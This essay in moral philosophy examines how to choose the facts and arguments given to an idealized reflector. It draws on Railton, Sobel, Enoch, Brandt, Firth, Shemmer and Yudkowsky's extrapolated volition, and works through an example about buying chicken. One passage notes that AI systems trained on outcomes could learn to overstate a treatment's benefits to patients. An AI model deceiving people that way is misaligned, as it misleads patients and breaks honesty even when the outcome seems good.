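# Choosing the information and arguments given to an idealized moral reflector

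## What an idealized reflector is and what it can be given

An idealized reflector is an imagined version of a person who thinks a question through with more information, more time and fewer mistakes than the actual person. In some ethical theories, the reflector's conclusions settle what the person should value, while in others they are evidence about it. The idea is also used in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing harm. Some researchers in that field have proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want after this kind of reflection, since what they ask for now may be based on ignorance.

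Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes the case of Lonnie, who is travelling abroad, feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. He does not know that he is dehydrated, which is common among tourists and often hard for them to detect by introspection. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while plenty of clear fluid would help him recover quickly. If Lonnie learned this, he would still want to feel better, but he would want to drink clear fluid instead of acting on his craving for milk.

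Lonnie's case is easy because a single fact settles it and nobody would dispute which one. For a harder question, such as how people should treat animals, someone has to decide what the reflector learns, at what length and in what order. The input package is everything the reflector receives, including its form and order.

### Three families of theory

On a full-information account, what is good for a person is what they would want, or would want for themselves, if fully informed. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges, on which the better of two options for someone is the one they prefer when fully acquainted with both. He counts Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Railton among its later defenders. Information can remove a desire, as in Sobel's example of a woman who is desperate to marry her high school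 sweetheart and doesn't know they are incompatible. It can also create one, since a person with no desire for pineapple might love the taste on trying it.

Railton starts with an actual individual, A, and imagines a counterpart, A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of A's body, mind, history and surroundings. A+ has these facts before his mind in concrete detail and does not merely believe them. We then ask what A+ would want A to want if he found himself in A's place. We don't ask what A+ wants for himself, because he has no use for further information, while A may badly need it. In Railton's view, fluids are good for Lonnie, the dehydrated traveler in his example, because of the facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances, and the wish of "Lonnie-Plus" follows from those facts. The account covers only a person's own good, and Railton treats moral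 rightness separately. He admits that some people's good might include things that the rest of us find repulsive. Philosophers still argue over informed preference theories of this kind. Fumagalli (2025), in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, contends that they are more plausible than their critics maintain.

Reflective equilibrium, which Rawls proposed, is a method for moral questions proper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments in the light of relevant argument and theory. A person starts from considered judgments, the moral judgments they hold with confidence and make when reasonably well informed, calm and without a personal stake. They look for general principles that would account for those judgments, then revise judgments or principles until the two agree.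 Rawls and Norman Daniels distinguish a narrow equilibrium, which fits principles to the starting judgments with few changes, from a wide one, which the person reaches only after weighing rival principles, the arguments for them and background theories. A background theory is about something other than the moral question at issue but still bears on which principles to accept. For instance, someone's principles of justice may depend on their view of individual agency, which may in turn depend on their view of free will.

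Usually, a real person seeks reflective equilibrium by working on their own opinions. Philosophers use an idealized reflector to describe the limit of this process, a person who has considered every principle and every argument. Writers on AI have recently taken an interest in the method. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares it to the cycles of critique and revision that developers use to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that such models could support a computational version of it. The comparison to training is loose, because a developer who trains a model on fixed written principles has already chosen them, whereas someone seeking a wide equilibrium must be ready to give up their own.

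The idea of extrapolated volition comes from AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that a superintelligent AI should begin by working out what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". The AI would act only where different people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky illustrates each condition with an example. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so he would ask for box B if he knew more. Thinking faster covers someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but would find a simpler way after another week's thought. Becoming the person one wishes to be covers a Fred who wants to kill Steve out of hatred but would be horrified by that wish if his hatred faded. Growing up together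 means that the AI should model people as they would develop in one another's company, since nobody's values form in isolation.

The story about the boxes depends on one undisputed fact, so it does not help with choosing among many facts. Yudkowsky recognizes that the real problem is harder. He imagines asking Fred, now a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, what the code of a benevolent AI should contain. This Fred would need whole disciplines, new skills and answers to moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. The education would take years, and different possible futures of the same Fred would probably write different AIs. The essay does not specify what Fred studies, in what order, or who teaches him. Its fullest description of the procedure is reaching into a mind, inserting new knowledge, leaving the person to think for a year and watching their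 opinions over fifty years of growing up.

Some of that silence is deliberate. Yudkowsky adds the condition that the AI should extrapolate people's wishes as they would wish it to, which leaves many choices to those people. He also concedes that the programmers must build a workable first procedure before anyone can ask it how people would want their wishes extrapolated, and that their choice will make huge differences. Somebody outside the process therefore still picks the first inputs. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that the phrase about knowing more already presupposes accuracy. Nobody can know a falsehood, so false inputs are ruled out, but any selection of truths is still possible. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of Yudkowsky's proposal on a website of explanatory articles, has people knowing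 everything the AI knows and considering "all the arguments". It also concedes that even a term like "know more" seems complicated and value-laden.

### Ana and the four input packages

Suppose Ana is confident that causing severe suffering for a minor pleasure is wrong, that buying factory-farmed chicken is permissible, and that animals matter less than people.

These judgments do not contradict one another as they stand. Eating chicken breaks Ana's rule against causing suffering only if the birds suffer severely, her buying it helps cause that suffering, the pleasure of eating it is minor, and the rule covers birds. The first two conditions are largely matters of fact. The last is a moral question, and her view that animals matter less does not settle it, because a creature can matter less than a person and still matter enough for severe suffering to outweigh a better lunch. If Ana counted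 a bird's pain at a hundredth of a person's, she would still need to know how much pain one meal causes. She could end up changing any of the three judgments, and which one she is pushed to reconsider depends a good deal on the information and arguments she is given.

With a package of all the empirical facts, she would know how much room the birds have, how fast they grow, whether their legs can bear their weight, how often stunning fails at slaughter, what researchers have found about pain in birds, and how a shop's orders respond when one customer stops buying. She would also know the workers' wages, the price of other protein for a poor family, and the colour of every feather. The facts alone would not show her which of them matter, and they would not change the scope of her rule.

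If Ana instead received every known argument, she would meet the claim that species is no better a reason than race for discounting someone's pain, and the reply that moral duties hold only among beings able to make agreements. She would also read that a single purchase changes nothing, that it changes something on average, and that the birds would never have lived if nobody bought chicken. Several of these arguments rest on factual claims that she could not check from the arguments alone. Arbital treats gaining knowledge and considering arguments as separate ways to improve a person. Its example for arguments is someone bent on revenge against the Capulets who could change their mind after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. A complete stock of facts would include the fact that philosophers have put forward these arguments, but Ana could know that without having weighed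 them.

Curated syntheses are prepared summaries that stand in for a larger body of facts or arguments. Ana might get twelve pages on the welfare of chickens and twelve on the ethics of eating them, which she could read in an afternoon. Her conclusions would then depend on who wrote the summaries, since an animal charity and a poultry trade association could each write twelve accurate pages that might overlap very little.

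A package of wide background theories would include theories of consciousness, which bear on which animals can feel; psychological accounts of why people sort animals into pets and food; and theories of what gives a being moral standing. These theories might never mention chicken. They bear most directly on Ana's view that animals matter less than people. That view loses some support if standing comes from the capacity to suffer, and gains some if standing comes from the capacity to reason about what to do. A psychological explanation of her view might also make her less confident in it, even if she learned nothing new about farms.

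In Yudkowsky's scheme, Ana's verdict would be combined with everyone else's. Arbital discusses a case close to hers, arguing that animal-rights activists need not seize control of the process to get animals protected. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a small group with strong objections could prevail. This is a guess about how strongly people would feel after extrapolation, and it assumes a good deal about what they would have learned during it.

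### How much the reflector can take in, and in what form

An unlimited reflector, such as Railton's A+ or the person at the limit of wide reflective equilibrium, can hold and compare everything at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the pure form of wide reflective equilibrium "impossibly demanding" because the stock of principles, arguments and theories keeps growing, and Rawls doubted that anyone could reach this ideal. He compared his own principles of justice with a few other familiar views and claimed only to have moved closer to it.

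A bounded reflector has limited memory, attention and time. If Ana gives three hours a week to the question for a year, she has about 150 hours, and time spent on the physiology of birds leaves less for moral theory. She cannot study all four packages in full, so someone must choose what to include, and that choice can change her conclusion even when everything included is true. Without these limits, Ana could study all four in full and would not need summaries.

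Yudkowsky's 2004 essay mostly describes a bounded reflector, such as a person given an extra week or a year to think, while Arbital describes people who think as fast as the AI and hear every argument. The difference matters because a more powerful reflector may reach conclusions that the original person cannot follow. Yudkowsky calls this distance, and measures it by how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to one's present self. Ana would agree with a short-distance conclusion once she heard the explanation, but would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. He suggests that long-distance conclusions should have much more power to stop an action than to require one.

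The information in a package can also take different forms. Ana could learn about crowding in a poultry shed from a figure in a table, a photograph or an hour spent inside one. Railton's and Brandt's accounts both restrict the form. Railton requires vivid knowledge, and Brandt's "cognitive psychotherapy" confronts a desire with relevant facts vividly and repeatedly. Form matters even more in Sobel's pineapple example, where the information that creates the new wish is the taste itself, which no description supplies. No amount of reading or visiting sheds will let Ana experience the life of a hen, and it is not obvious what being fully informed about it would mean for her.

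The order in which a reflector receives information and arguments may also matter. Ana may see the inside of the shed before or after she reads that one purchase changes nothing, and if her final views depend on which comes first, her reflection is path dependent. Railton raises this worry in a footnote. We often know how a person's wishes would change after one small correction, and a large change in belief could be a sequence of small ones, so perhaps we can extrapolate all the way to A+. This works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, and he calls that "a big 'if'".

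Even the wording of a single item can matter. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper might ask what this person would request after learning about circular preferences and realizing that theirs are circular. If the answer varies widely with how the helper explains the concept, Arbital suggests falling back on something simpler, such as letting the person choose among all three toppings at once.

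## Deciding what the added information is for

The reason for telling Ana more than she already knows affects what belongs in her package. On almost any view of what the added information is for, Lonnie's package would include the fact that he is dehydrated, but Ana's case is less simple. Someone who only wants her to get the facts right would tell her how often stunning fails at slaughter, but could leave out the argument that compares species with race. Someone who wants her to reach the correct moral view would probably include both.

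### Enoch's watch

The most obvious reason for informing people is that informed people are more often right. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argues that many theorists who idealize are not entitled to this reason. He compares idealization to improving a watch. It makes sense for someone who wants to know the time to charge the battery and clean the mechanism, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would do no harm, because, Enoch writes, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading".

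Anyone who believes that there are truths about how people should treat birds, regardless of how people feel about it, can justify informing Ana in the same way as charging the battery. Subjectivists about well-being cannot use this justification when the question is what is good for a person. They think something is good for a person because that person wants it or has a similar attitude towards it, so there is no separate fact for a better-informed desire to track. Enoch thinks they must therefore either rely on people's actual desires, which gives their theory a clear motivation but wrong answers in cases like Lonnie's, or rely on informed desires, which gives better answers but leaves them without their reason for preferring those desires.

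Enoch also considers three other justifications. The first is that informed desires give the right answers. Enoch objects that philosophers could devise any number of theories that do so, and that a theory needs something else in its favour. The second, which David Lewis suggested, appeals to everyday practice, since people who are unsure whether something would be good for them often try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replies that they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact to find. Third, a subjectivist could concede that everyday thinking about value is confused and offer informed desire as a replacement. Enoch accepts that his argument does not defeat this version. As Sobel points out, several well-known defenders of idealization, including Brandt and Railton, offered their accounts as replacements of this kind, so the challenge weakens existing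 theories less than the watch example suggests.

### Sobel's reply

Sobel thinks subjectivists can give a better justification, which he illustrates with an ice cream tasting. To find out which flavour someone likes best, a tester might cleanse the person's palate between samples, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case the taste of toothpaste spoils whichever flavour comes first. The tester has good reasons for these steps without knowing which flavour will win, and could even run the test double-blind. Each step gives the taster a more accurate idea of what eating that flavour is like. What it is like is an ordinary fact, not a fact about value, so a subjectivist can consistently want people to get it right.

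Sobel adds that a desire formed on a false picture of an option is in a sense not a desire for that option. The woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines, which is not the one she would get. Sobel takes his ideal from Sidgwick, who described a person with "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual," of what getting the desired thing would be like.

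This purpose requires less than full information, since many truths do nothing to show a person what an option would be like. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams, who held a similar view about reasons for action, asked only that the person have no false beliefs, and that Lewis asked only for accurate powers of imagination. Sobel also mentions a different justification, that people are more rational the more their desires rest on complete and accurate facts, but he sets it aside because it doesn't seem to be what most subjectivists had in mind. If every true belief made Ana more rational, she would have to learn the colour of every feather, which she doesn't need for an accurate picture of what she is choosing.

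Enoch also argues that subjectivists tie a person's good to their desires so that it won't be alien to them, and that only actual desires can do this. Sobel replies that when visitors ask locals which restaurants are good, few would feel that the preferences they form as a result belong to someone else. People can also feel alienated from desires they actually have. This reply is convincing for small corrections, but less so for a reflector who has learned so much that the original person could barely recognize them.

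Sobel's reply seems to succeed as a defence of idealization about well-being, but it helps less with Ana's question. An accurate picture of buying a chicken would include what happened to the bird, since that is part of what she is choosing. It would not settle how far her rule against causing suffering extends.

### Doing without idealization

Some philosophers think that subjectivists could avoid Enoch's challenge by giving up idealization. In *Philosopher Spotlight*, Lin (2021) describes an article in which he argues that subjectivists need not count only the attitudes people would have if they were fully informed or fully rational. Lin himself rejects subjectivism, partly because of its implications for the well-being of newborn babies.

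Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, discusses a case often used to argue for idealizing. People who live under oppression may come to want only what they can get, and a theory that counts those wants seems to imply that they are doing well once they get it. Lemaire argues that replacing their wants with idealized ones is a mistake, and that subjectivism without idealization can explain why their well-being involves more than satisfying these wants. Dorsey argues that subjectivism does require idealization, though not in the way most subjectivists think, and that both critics and defenders of idealization have missed how many different roles it can play.

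Information is still useful on a theory that counts only actual desires, because people can use it to get what they already want, as Lonnie can. The same is true in Williams's example of a man who wants gin and is about to drink petrol by mistake. Sobel discusses a view of this kind from Donald Hubin, who gives authority to what a person actually wants for its own sake. When someone gets what they thought they wanted and is disappointed, Hubin takes the disappointment as a sign that they never wanted the thing for its own sake.

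### Mistakes about means and conflicts between values

Lonnie and the man with the petrol are making instrumental mistakes, which are mistakes about how to get what they want. If a person's goals are clear and consistent, enough information will remove these mistakes, and we don't need a theory of idealization to explain why that is an improvement. Most people's values are neither clear nor consistent, so cases like these can make idealization look easier than it is.

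Suppose Ana learns every relevant fact, including that the birds suffer severely and that her purchases contribute to it. Her judgments now conflict. She could stop buying chicken, restrict her rule to people, or decide that a good lunch is more than a minor pleasure. She can't work out which to choose just from what she has learned about farms. David Hume held that we can't learn what to want for its own sake from knowledge of the world, and if he was right, even complete knowledge wouldn't be enough.

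Facts help a little with conflicts of this kind. They can show that a conflict is not real, for instance if the birds turn out to hardly suffer. They can also weaken one side of a conflict, for instance by explaining how Ana came to hold a view. But learning that she had copied her neighbours would make her less sure only if she already thought that copying was a poor way to form moral views, and that belief is one of her own values, which no fact in the package could supply.

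There is still a case for giving Ana everything. Once a person has all the facts, nothing more they could learn would settle what remains undecided, so it is up to them. This is a good reason for Ana to wait for the facts before deciding, but it doesn't show her how to decide. She will have to settle, for instance, how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong reaction to a particular case. A physicist can defend a preference for simple theories by arguing that such theories have often turned out to be true, but someone who denies that there are independent truths about value can't defend a preference for simple principles in that way.

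Ana's own attitudes could instead decide how she should reflect, but her present ones may not settle the question, since she could be as divided about how to make up her mind as she is about chicken. Even if she has a firm view, following it without question would exempt it from the criticism that her other views face in reflection. She might favour a method that stops early and leaves her permanently ignorant.

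Using the attitudes Ana would have after reflection is circular, because we can't say what those attitudes are until we know how she reflects. It is also too easy a test to pass. If an animal charity ran her education for a year, she might be grateful for its choice of material, but she might be just as grateful if the poultry trade association had run it. She might even be grateful for a method that worked by manipulating her.

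Someone who still wants to use Ana's attitudes can hope that most sensible methods would lead her to similar conclusions, or accept that the answer will be vague in places. This vagueness may be tolerable. The people Ana could become might disagree about buying chicken but all agree that tormenting birds for fun is wrong, and that would be enough to rule it out for her.

### Three rules for admitting material

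Each of these purposes gives a different rule for deciding what goes into a package.

If the added information is meant to remove mistakes, it should correct the false beliefs behind the person's desires and judgments. Theorists who count only actual desires can accept this rule. Sobel's standard would also supply experiences the person lacks, such as the taste of pineapple, and these experiences can change what the person wants for its own sake.

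If the purpose is to find an independent truth, the rule is to supply whatever makes the person more likely to find it. This reliability rule can admit arguments and background theories as well as facts, and it can exclude true information that tends to mislead. Its weakness is that someone has to measure reliability, and there is no agreed list of correct moral answers to compare with Ana's. If the people assembling her package use their own moral views as the list, they will call her reliable when she agrees with them. One safeguard, suggested by Sobel's double-blind tasting, is to defend each item without mentioning the verdict it is likely to produce.

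If the purpose is to find out what the person would conclude by her own standards, the rule is to give her what she would endorse seeing. This rule has all the problems of appealing to her present or future attitudes.

The factual part of reliability is easier to measure, and *Position* emphasizes this. It proposes that developers hold AI systems to a minimum standard of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness before adapting them to anyone's values. It contrasts this standard with Yudkowsky's scheme, which nobody can apply without first solving the whole problem of extrapolation. Developers can already check accuracy by testing whether the things an AI calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and by scoring its forecasts.

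*Position* recommends these tests over asking people whether they like an AI's answers, because people tend to reward agreement with what they already believe. Asking them what they would prefer if a particular belief were false is better, but their existing beliefs can still influence the reply. *Position* also calls for research on AI systems that learn what people would prefer given accurate information about consequences, which is close to the correction rule.

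The paper considers the objection that its standard is a product of Western culture. It grants that any defence of the standard comes from some tradition, but argues that accuracy still depends on reality and not on what a population prefers. That seems right about accuracy. But the paper contains no experiment on moral reflection, and accuracy tests would not settle what to tell Ana, because an AI with perfect forecasting scores would still have to choose from thousands of true things.

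### Where the rules disagree about Ana

Suppose Ana falsely believes that the chickens she buys had plenty of room and that stunning never fails. The correction rule would put the true figures in her package, along with the effect of one purchase on a shop's orders if she is wrong about that. It would leave out workers' wages unless her view of chicken depends on them. It would also leave out the comparison between species and race, because she has made no factual error about it.

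The reliability rule would admit the same figures. It would also admit the comparison with race, the reply that duties depend on agreements, and theories of moral standing, if they improve her judgment. To apply the endorsement rule, we would have to ask her. She might welcome the figures and the arguments but refuse to watch footage from inside a slaughterhouse because she thinks it would upset her without teaching her anything.

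The two rules disagree most sharply if Ana would rather not know how the birds die. The correction rule requires telling the reflector anyway, while the endorsement rule, applied to her present attitudes, forbids it. Most theorists who idealize would side with the correction rule, since a reflector who could veto every unwelcome fact might end up no better informed than the actual person. They then need a justification that doesn't depend on Ana's consent. Sobel's would work, because if she refuses to know what she is choosing, her preference is for something other than the actual option.

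The correction and reliability rules can also conflict. If Ana hears about a single botched slaughter, she will lose her false belief that stunning never fails, but she may come to think that it fails most of the time. Under the reliability rule, she would get the failure rate with the story or not hear it at all. In principle, the rule could even justify lying to her. If she tends to underrate animal pain, an exaggerated figure might bring her closer to the truth about how to treat birds. *Position* discusses the same problem in AI systems trained on outcomes, which could learn to overstate a treatment's benefits because confident patients follow the treatment more closely. *Position* rules out this deception whatever the benefit, even if idealized people would approve of it, but allows a system to choose its framing and emphasis and to give information in stages.

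For the factual part of Ana's package, the correction rule has the broadest support. A subjectivist can accept it because it serves what Ana wants, and a believer in independent moral truth can accept it because false beliefs usually make her judgment less reliable. The moral arguments lack this shared support. Anyone who includes them has to claim either that they make Ana's judgment more reliable, which nobody can yet measure, or that she would want to hear them, which may depend on what she has already heard.

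## Deciding which facts to supply

Correcting Ana's false beliefs would still leave her ignorant of many facts. If she has never thought about how fast chickens grow, she has no false belief about it to correct. Whoever assembles her package therefore has to decide which missing facts to add. Philosophers have proposed several standards, which differ in how far they go beyond what anyone actually knows.

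### Four standards

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, began with Thomas Hobbes's view that whatever a man desires is good for him. He objected that a man may want champagne that he knows will disagree with him, because he foresees the bad effects without feeling them in advance. Sidgwick therefore considered defining a man's good as what he would want if he foresaw and properly imagined all the consequences of seeking it. He found this inadequate too, because some choices alter what people want. A man can live until death as "a contented pig" and never regret it, although he might have been something better. To cover such cases, Sidgwick required the man to foresee and imagine "all the consequences of all the different lines of conduct open to him".

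This standard covers everything that depends on the choice, including the sort of person the chooser would become under each option. It leaves out the past, except where the past affects what would happen next. Sidgwick thought that it involved no value judgment, since what someone would want under these conditions is a matter of fact, though a hypothetical one. But he preferred to define a person's good as what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason.

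Roderick Firth's standard is much wider, and it concerns moral judgments, not a person's own good. In 1952 he proposed that a moral judgment is true or false depending on how an ideal observer would react. According to Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, this observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts and also omnipercipient, meaning roughly that he can picture those facts as vividly as if he were perceiving them. Firth accepted that any plausible description of the observer would be "a partial description of God". The observer lacks only ethical knowledge, and he must lack it because if he already knew which acts were wrong, his reaction would just express that knowledge and could not be what makes them wrong.

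Ben-Moshe objects that we have no obvious way to find out how such a being would react, and no obvious reason to follow him. He prefers Adam Smith's impartial spectator, a well-informed bystander with no stake in the matter, whom people learn to imagine by judging others and noticing how others judge them. The spectator needs far fewer facts, chiefly how things look to everyone concerned, but someone has to decide who is concerned. Ben-Moshe points out that a spectator who shared the norms of a slaveholding society might consider only the slaveholders, so he has the spectator consider all the people an action affects. Ana is trying to decide, among other things, whether hens should count too.

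Brandt required less information than Firth or Sidgwick. Loeb (1995) summarizes his cognitive psychotherapy as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic", but the facts are only those available to the person, meaning what the science of the day accepts and what public evidence supports. Suppose someone wants a drug whose long-term harm nobody has yet discovered. If the desire survives learning everything doctors currently know, Brandt has to count it as rational. Rosati (1995) says that Brandt's theory is therefore not quite a full-information account, and that full information is the natural next step in reply to the fairly obvious objections to his limit. An advantage of the limit is that people could collect most of the facts.

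Railton's standard has no such limit, and it centres on one person. Besides the facts about A and his circumstances, A+ knows the laws of nature, so he can work out what would happen if A chose differently. In Lonnie's case, A+ knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids and whether Lonnie could come to like them. A+ also knows undiscovered facts that concern A, but presumably not facts about a distant galaxy, although "circumstances" has no clear boundary.

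### The relevance problem

All these standards let in far more facts than anyone would think worth telling Ana. If more birds hatch because she keeps buying chicken, the colours of their feathers are among the consequences of her choice. To shorten the list, we need a test of relevance.

We would include too many facts if we counted a fact as relevant whenever learning it would change the person's desire. Suppose Ana learns how many bacteria live in her mouth and no longer wants chicken. That fact would have put her off lentils just as much. Or suppose she learns that the farmer looks exactly like a teacher who humiliated her at school, and she no longer wants his chicken. Neither fact helps her decide whether to buy it. The test also saves little work, because we would have to predict her response to every fact before leaving any out. We would have to consider combinations too, since some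 facts would change her desire only together. The price of lentils, for example, might change it only if she also learned that they could replace the protein in chicken.

Alternatively, we could count a fact as relevant if it ought to change the desire. This excludes the bacteria and the farmer's face. But anyone who says that Ana ought to respond to how often stunning fails but not to the farmer's face has already decided that the birds' suffering matters to her choice. That is a value judgment Ana was going to make for herself. This is especially awkward for subjectivists, who hoped to explain value using only facts and desires but would now need a value judgment to select the facts. Ben-Moshe similarly argues that it would be circular to define an ideal observer's conditions as whatever leads to the right results.

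We could tighten the first test by counting only facts that change the person's desire for one particular option. This would rule out the bacteria, which would put Ana off any food, but not the farmer's face, which puts her off his chicken specifically.

Railton needs no test for choosing facts, because he gives A+ all the facts about A and his circumstances. He notes that people sometimes suspect they have fixed on a few striking features of an option, and complete information might correct this, since the farmer's face would be one detail among millions. He also suggests that desires vary systematically with beliefs, so a complete description of A+'s beliefs might settle what A+ wants, though he admits that this depends on another large assumption. Even if he is right, this shows only that there is a definite answer, which the farmer's face might still have helped to produce. Critics also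 doubt that anyone could hold all the facts in mind at once.

Sobel's reason for idealizing suggests a better test, which is to supply the facts that give the person an accurate grasp of what each option would be like. Facts about the bacteria and the farmer's face fail this test, because they make lunch unpleasant only once Ana knows them. But it is hard to say how much an option includes. "Having chicken for lunch" and "paying for someone to raise and kill a bird" can describe the same act, and someone could imagine the lunch accurately without thinking of the bird. Sidgwick's formula helps because it lets us ask how the outcomes of Ana's options differ. The facts she is given should then include any difference her purchases make to the birds, whether or not she already cares about it.

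This combination is still too narrow. Suppose Ana promised her sister last year that she would give up chicken. The promise is not an outcome of anything she can do now, but many people would think it bears on what she should do. To include such facts, we could add any fact that a serious defender of one of the rival answers would cite. People who defend eating chicken might cite the price of other protein for a poor family, their opponents would cite cases where stunning fails, and someone would cite the promise. The farmer's face would be left out because nobody would cite it. We would still have to judge which answers are serious, but that is a much weaker judgment than deciding which is right. We would also need to know the moral arguments before choosing the facts, even if Ana never heard the arguments.

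Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, avoids the relevance problem by arguing that only the satisfaction of actual desires contributes to well-being. He rejects two reasons for correcting desires with information, namely that some desires rest on false beliefs and that others are missing because the person lacks true beliefs. Most of the relevance problem comes from trying to supply the missing desires. Someone who accepted only the point about false beliefs would return to the correction rule and its fairly short list of facts.

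### What the informed self wants for the actual self

Once the reflector has learned a lot, its wishes for itself may no longer suit the original person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes a labourer with little education whose informed self has learned mathematics and enjoys proving complicated theorems. We learn very little about what would be good for the labourer from the informed self's wish to work on a hard problem.

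This is why Railton asks what A+ would want for A, not for himself. Shemmer illustrates the difference with wine. An informed self who has tasted many good wines may want an expensive bottle for himself. But he knows that the actual self cannot appreciate it enough to justify the price, so he doesn't want the actual self to want it. The facts that the informed self has to consider therefore include the actual self's ignorance and untrained palate.

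The distinction matters less for moral questions. If Ana's informed self concluded that buying chicken was wrong because of what the birds go through, it would be strange for her to add that buying it was fine for the actual Ana, who doesn't know about their suffering. Ana's ignorance might excuse her, but it wouldn't reduce the suffering.

### Shemmer's objection

Shemmer argues that the informed self needs some standard for turning his own wishes into advice, and that Railton doesn't provide one. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, it doesn't follow that cleaning it would be good for the neighbour. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means promoting someone's good, which is what the theory was meant to explain. Shemmer thinks explaining the advice about wine by what the actual self would enjoy is circular for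 the same reason.

Shemmer proposes a weaker requirement, based on respect for the person's autonomy. The informed self should want the actual self to have a desire only if the actual self, or someone he has good reason to trust, could in principle see the justification for it. Shemmer imagines being about to drink a glass of bitter lemonade, which he dislikes, believing it is gin. It would be unreasonable for his informed self to want his desire to drink it simply to vanish, for no reason he could understand. If he already knew everything the informed self knows, he would be the informed self. So Shemmer supposes instead that the actual self learns what his informed self wants for him and has good grounds for going along with it.

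Some advice meets this requirement. If the glass contains petrol, someone can test the liquid, and the drinker already wants to stay alive. But suppose he has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his informed self has tried vanilla and prefers it. The preference comes from the taste and serves no goal that the actual self already has, so Shemmer thinks the informed self has no justification to offer. It would not help to say that vanilla produces a particular delight that the actual self remembers and wants again, because nobody could check that the two experiences feel the same. Shemmer adds that the informed self's preferences may change as he keeps having new experiences, so advice based on them would not give a settled answer.

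The resulting theory makes what is good for someone depend on the desires they have, or have good reason to acquire, together with information that is at least in principle public. This brings Railton's view closer to Brandt's again, although it includes public evidence that nobody has collected yet. Shemmer shows that the theory conflicts with ordinary judgment. He imagines going to see a Bond film because he is in the mood for an action film. The film is good, but watching it makes him want something subtler, and he has a terrible time. Nothing he could have learned beforehand would have given him a reason to choose a drama, yet we would naturally say that a drama would have been better for him. Shemmer leaves open whether we should give up the theory or the judgment.

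Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, tends to agree with Shemmer and raises a related problem. David is miserable in a foreign country. He wants to turn on the radio, though there is only boring news, because he doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. If we say the festival would be good for him because he already loves music, his good depends on his present desires, and we have nothing to say about people who have never heard music. If we say he would love music once he was informed, it is unclear why this should matter to David as he is now.

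A defender of Railton could answer both of them that, on his account, what is good for a person depends on facts about them, including their ability to acquire new tastes. Someone who would love vanilla therefore has the relevant trait before trying it, and nobody needs to justify vanilla to him in advance, because he can try a spoonful. In Railton's example, Lonnie might drink a bottle of 7-Up by chance, feel better, and over several trips come to want clear drinks when he is ill abroad, without ever learning why they help.

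This answer is fairly convincing about what is good for a person. Shemmer's requirement is more useful as a limit on what others may do with the informed self's advice, since a man who has never tasted vanilla could reasonably refuse to let anyone change his order because of that advice. Yudkowsky expresses a similar concern when he suggests that conclusions should have less power to require an action if they are hard to explain to the person.

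### Facts about oneself

Some of the facts that Railton gives A+ are about A himself. Facts about A's tastes and capacities help predict what an option would be like for him. Facts about where a desire came from don't describe any option, but they can affect how much he trusts the desire.

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, discusses Brandt's example of a Harvard professor who is offered a job in Los Angeles. The professor would prefer the new job if he weren't "appalled by the thought of detaching himself from Harvard", so more information about Los Angeles would probably make little difference. He might learn more by asking how he came to feel this way about Harvard and how long the feeling would last. Velleman thinks cognitive psychotherapy may well extinguish an aversion of this sort.

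A test based on what the options are like would leave out the origin of the aversion, because knowing it doesn't give the professor a more accurate picture of either job. If we include origins on other grounds, we have to be even-handed, because all desires and judgments have origins. Suppose Ana's package explains that she learned to discount animals from her family, but not that her rule against causing suffering came from a story she read as a child. She might then doubt only the first judgment, even though both have equally ordinary origins. It would be fairer to tell her the origins of all three of her judgments, or of none.

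Another problem with predictions about a person is that reading them can make them false. If Ana reads that she would miss chicken badly for three months, she may dread giving it up and find it harder, or she may take the prediction as a challenge. Railton compares this to how asking people about their preferences can change their answers. He thinks it should make us cautious when we say what someone's interests are, but he doesn't think it is a reason for scepticism. The problem doesn't arise for an imagined A+, who can know how A would react without A finding out.

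### Ana's list under each standard

Suppose the question is whether Ana should keep buying chicken. On Firth's theory, the observer has the facts and Ana does not, but we can still ask which facts about her case he would have.

| Fact | Sidgwick | Firth | Brandt | Railton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often stunning fails | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A capacity for pain in birds that nobody has discovered | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
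| The feather colours of chickens she ate last year | No | Yes | No | Unclear |
| How she would feel after a year without chicken | Yes | Yes | As far as evidence allows | Yes |
| How she came to think that animals matter less | Only through its effects | Yes | If there is evidence | Yes |
| Her promise to her sister | Only through its effects | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries for Sidgwick and Railton assume that what happens to the birds is among the consequences of Ana's choice or part of her circumstances. Both philosophers were defining a person's own good, so her informed self could know all about the birds and still conclude that buying chicken was good for her, which would leave open whether it was wrong.

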